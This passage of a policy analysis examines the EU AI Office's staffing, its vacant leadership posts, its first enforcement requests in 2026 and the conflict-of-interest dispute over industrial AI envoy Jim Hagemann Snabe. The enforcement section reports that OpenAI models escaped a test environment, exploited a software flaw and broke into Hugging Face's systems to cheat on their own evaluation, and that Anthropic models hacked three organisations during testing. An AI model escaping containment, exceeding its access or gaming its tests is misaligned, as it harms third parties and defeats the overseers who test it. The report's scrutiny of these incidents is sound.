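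Two more figures appeared just before the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit, apparently the AI Safety unit, had 36 staff. Three days later McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that 38 additional people would start monitoring AI companies, though it is unclear whether all 38 were new to the office. The European Commission's latest plan, in *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), is to add about 40 posts in 2027.

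| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 100 | Planned staff of the whole office | Kroet |
| May 2024 | 140 | Planned staff of the whole office, about 80 of them still to hire | Commission announcement and press reports |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Staff of the whole office, about 30 of them working on the AI Act | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | Full-time posts in the whole office | Kroet |
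| About September 2025 | Over 125 | Staff of the whole office | Transformer |
| June 2026 | Over 140 | Staff of the whole office, over 40 of them in the AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | Staff of the evaluation unit | Stan |
| 31 July 2026 | 38 | Additional people to monitor AI companies | McNeil |
| 2027 | About 40 | Planned contract posts for enforcing the AI Act | European Commission |

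The Commission took about two years to reach the 140 staff it had announced in May 2024. It fell far short of Voss's target. He had wanted two of the office's units to have more staff by December 2025 than the whole office appeared to have in June 2026. If all 38 people in McNeil's report were new, and the Commission fills every post planned for 2027 without losing anyone, the office will have about 220 staff.

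Those 40 posts depend on budget negotiations. They are also temporary, with a first contract of one year and extensions up to a total of six. Applicants must be EU citizens. These terms are unlikely to attract many people from AI companies.

Pay was already a problem in 2025. Transformer found recent job advertisements offering between $55,000 and $120,000, with little tax, which was far less than top AI companies pay technical staff. Hiring took several months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said there was probably also an unwritten preference for a mix of nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said few European nationals had the right skills, and many of those who did preferred the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

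The British AI Security Institute, which studies advanced models but has no comparable law to enforce, had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and pay more than the usual civil service rates. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

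The MEPs were right to worry about staffing, but the obstacles have little to do with who runs the office. An internationally known director would have faced the same pay scales, citizenship rule and budget. Such a director might have pushed harder for exceptions, as the British institute's founders did. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it could work like "great startups within government" because its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. But the Commission's leadership and the EU's lawmakers would have had to agree to any exceptions for the AI Office.

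### The two empty posts

When the office opened in June 2024, it had no head of the AI Safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Reports that year said Dragoș Tudorache would run the unit, but the Commission gave the job to Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025. Delescluse, like Sioli, had a background in policy, with two decades of experience in digital policy, according to Bertuzzi. During the 18 months in which the unit, which evaluates the most capable models, had no permanent head, experts wrote the code of practice and model providers' duties took effect.

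The Commission advertised the adviser post in November and December 2024, after failing to find a suitable official inside the EU institutions. Dozens of people applied, but a senior official told Kroet in May 2025 that recruitment was still under way. According to Bertuzzi, the post was still empty that December, a year after applications closed. No appointment is known to have followed.

Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a suitable scientist, and the internal search failed. They contrasted the office's two vacancies with the faster hiring at the British and American institutes. They also questioned whether one office should promote AI, make it safe and regulate it, since those aims often conflict. They suggested that the office might have to concentrate on regulation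 if the Commission's rules prevented it from recruiting outside scientists. A new European research institution, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, could then take over promoting AI.

Their warning that the office would struggle to recruit specialists without a well-qualified adviser has proved only partly right. The first member of the AI Safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. The Commission also recruited 27 technology specialists for the office in two rounds of hiring in 2024. Virkkunen told Müller that by June 2026 most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

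Brauner, Möller and Grosse-Holz all joined while both posts were empty and Sioli was director. So the office could attract good people without a famous scientist at the top, though it might have attracted more with one. Outsiders can't tell from the three recruits' job titles how well they test models. Until the Commission publishes some of the office's evaluations, outsiders have to judge the unit mostly by its members' previous employers.

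The MEPs had wanted an open search for the director, and the search for the adviser gives a rough idea of how that might have gone. It drew plenty of applicants but led to no appointment for at least a year. The comparison is imperfect because the adviser needs rarer scientific knowledge and the Commission's preference for a European narrowed the field. The delay may also have had more to do with slow procedures than with the lack of a good candidate. Still, if a search for a director had taken as long, the office could have been without a permanent head when the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

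Sioli's own position has attracted less attention. In December 2025 Bertuzzi reported that a recent departure would bring further changes to the office's leadership. There is no known announcement of a new director replacing Sioli, and no known public confirmation from late 2026 that she is still in the post.

### The first months of enforcement

Independence is harder to measure than staffing. The best evidence would be a case in which the office's staff recommended action against a company and the Commission's leadership either backed them or gave way to lobbying, but documents showing this usually come out years later, if at all. For now, the most visible sign is how the office responds when a powerful company may have broken the rules.

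It had an early opportunity in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Stan, the models had used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, in order to cheat on their own evaluation. On 31 July, two days before the office's powers began, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations during testing.

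In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as a first test of the rules. Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models. The office had already reviewed documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. These details of Euronews' reporting come from a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

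On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission also wanted to know whether the hacks had affected any EU-based organisations.

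The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the models got out during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had already disputed the act's reach when the requests became public (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the Commission drops the matter, it may have lost its nerve or concluded that it would lose in court.

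The requests alone are weak evidence about the office's independence, because the office risks little by making them and a company can answer them without changing anything. A large fine, or an order to restrict a model, would be much stronger evidence because it could start a political fight with Washington. McNeil noted that recent EU antitrust fines on American companies had irked President Donald Trump.

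Critics have mostly focused on the office's resources and pace. In 2025 Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that the office needed more staff to meet the law's deadlines and called the slow hiring "concerning". News of the requests came about ten weeks after the office's powers began, although both companies had disclosed their incidents before it had those powers. That is not obviously slow for a first case, especially if the office spent some of that time reading what the companies had already handed over.

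Staffing also affects independence, because an office with few specialists has to rely more on what companies tell it. The Commission has tried to reduce that reliance with a confidential reporting tool for people who work in the industry, and it can interview companies' employees during an investigation. Neither would help much without enough staff who understand the information they receive.

It is difficult to judge Sioli personally by these cases, because Virkkunen and the Commission's spokespeople have spoken for the office in public and the Commission takes the formal decisions. There is no known instance of Sioli giving way to a company, or of her superiors overruling her in a company's favour. The evidence does not support a charge that she, as an insider, has been too soft on the industry, but the office has not yet faced a decision that would test this.

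### The Siemens chairman as adviser

The sharpest dispute about independence has been over Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Siemens chairman, who does not work for the AI Office. The Commission appointed him as its envoy for industrial AI on 3 June 2026, and he is an unpaid special adviser to von der Leyen and Virkkunen until 31 March 2027. He is to write a report with recommendations. His remit includes data centres, chips, large language models and how innovation fits with EU law, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*.

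In 2026 the Commission chose Snabe as an adviser on promoting AI, citing expertise "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission". The three MEPs had wanted an outsider to lead the AI Office for much the same reason, but in 2024 the Commission gave that job, which includes enforcing the rules, to one of its own staff.

Snabe agreed to suspend his roles on the advisory board of Google Cloud and the board of C3.ai, a company that sells AI software to businesses. He remained chair of Siemens, which some MEPs accuse of trying to weaken the AI Act during the negotiations. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov also listed as possible conflicts his board seats at Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry.

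In their priority question, Benifei and 40 other centre-left MEPs asked for Snabe's mandate and declaration of interests, as well as the selection procedure and the conflict-of-interest assessment. They also asked when he would have to withdraw from a discussion and what would stop one company from gaining "privileged access and undue influence". The Commission did not regard his position at Siemens as a conflict. Its digital spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews that the Commission was "fully behind the AI Act" and that Snabe was there for "the other side", meaning innovation.

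That answer is partly convincing, since Snabe has no known part in the office's investigations. But he advises Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the office, and his advice covers the models the office regulates. Google makes some of those models, and he advised its cloud business until he took up the post. He has only suspended his Google role, so he could return to it in April 2027.

The Commission said little about how it would manage such risks. On 4 June another spokesperson, Balázs Ujvári, gave no details when journalists asked about them, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). The next day he promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards", Eunews reported. In August the Commission replied to the MEPs that it could not release documents from its conflict-of-interest assessment because of privacy concerns,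 according to Borak's *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* (2026).

Privacy is a reasonable ground for keeping some of Snabe's financial details confidential, but a weaker one for withholding the whole assessment. The Commission could have published its conclusions and a list of the subjects he must not advise on.

Four civil-society groups asked the Commission to cancel the AI envoy's appointment. Their letter of 10 June, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), cited a rule that commissioners must ensure their special advisers' outside activities do not conflict with their duties. The Commission did not reply. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September and asked the Commission to answer the letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026).

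By November the European Ombudsman had apparently moved on from the missing reply to the question of whether the appointment itself followed the rules. Euronews recalled a precedent from 2015, in which the Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to address concerns about conflicts of interest when it made the German politician Edmund Stoiber a special adviser.

Snabe's critics object mainly to his outside interests, which they say no procedure could have made acceptable. By contrast, the three MEPs who complained in 2024, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, asked about procedure. They did not allege a conflict of interest, and none is known in Sioli's case. Because of her long career in the Commission, she could be accused of being too close to her superiors, but not of serving a company.

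Both disputes involve secrecy, since Benifei and his colleagues also asked how the Commission had selected Snabe. Snabe was still the Commission's envoy on 1 December, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Von der Leyens KI-Berater will unmenschliche Jobs ersetzen* (2026). The Ombudsman has not announced a finding, and Snabe's term may end before she announces one.
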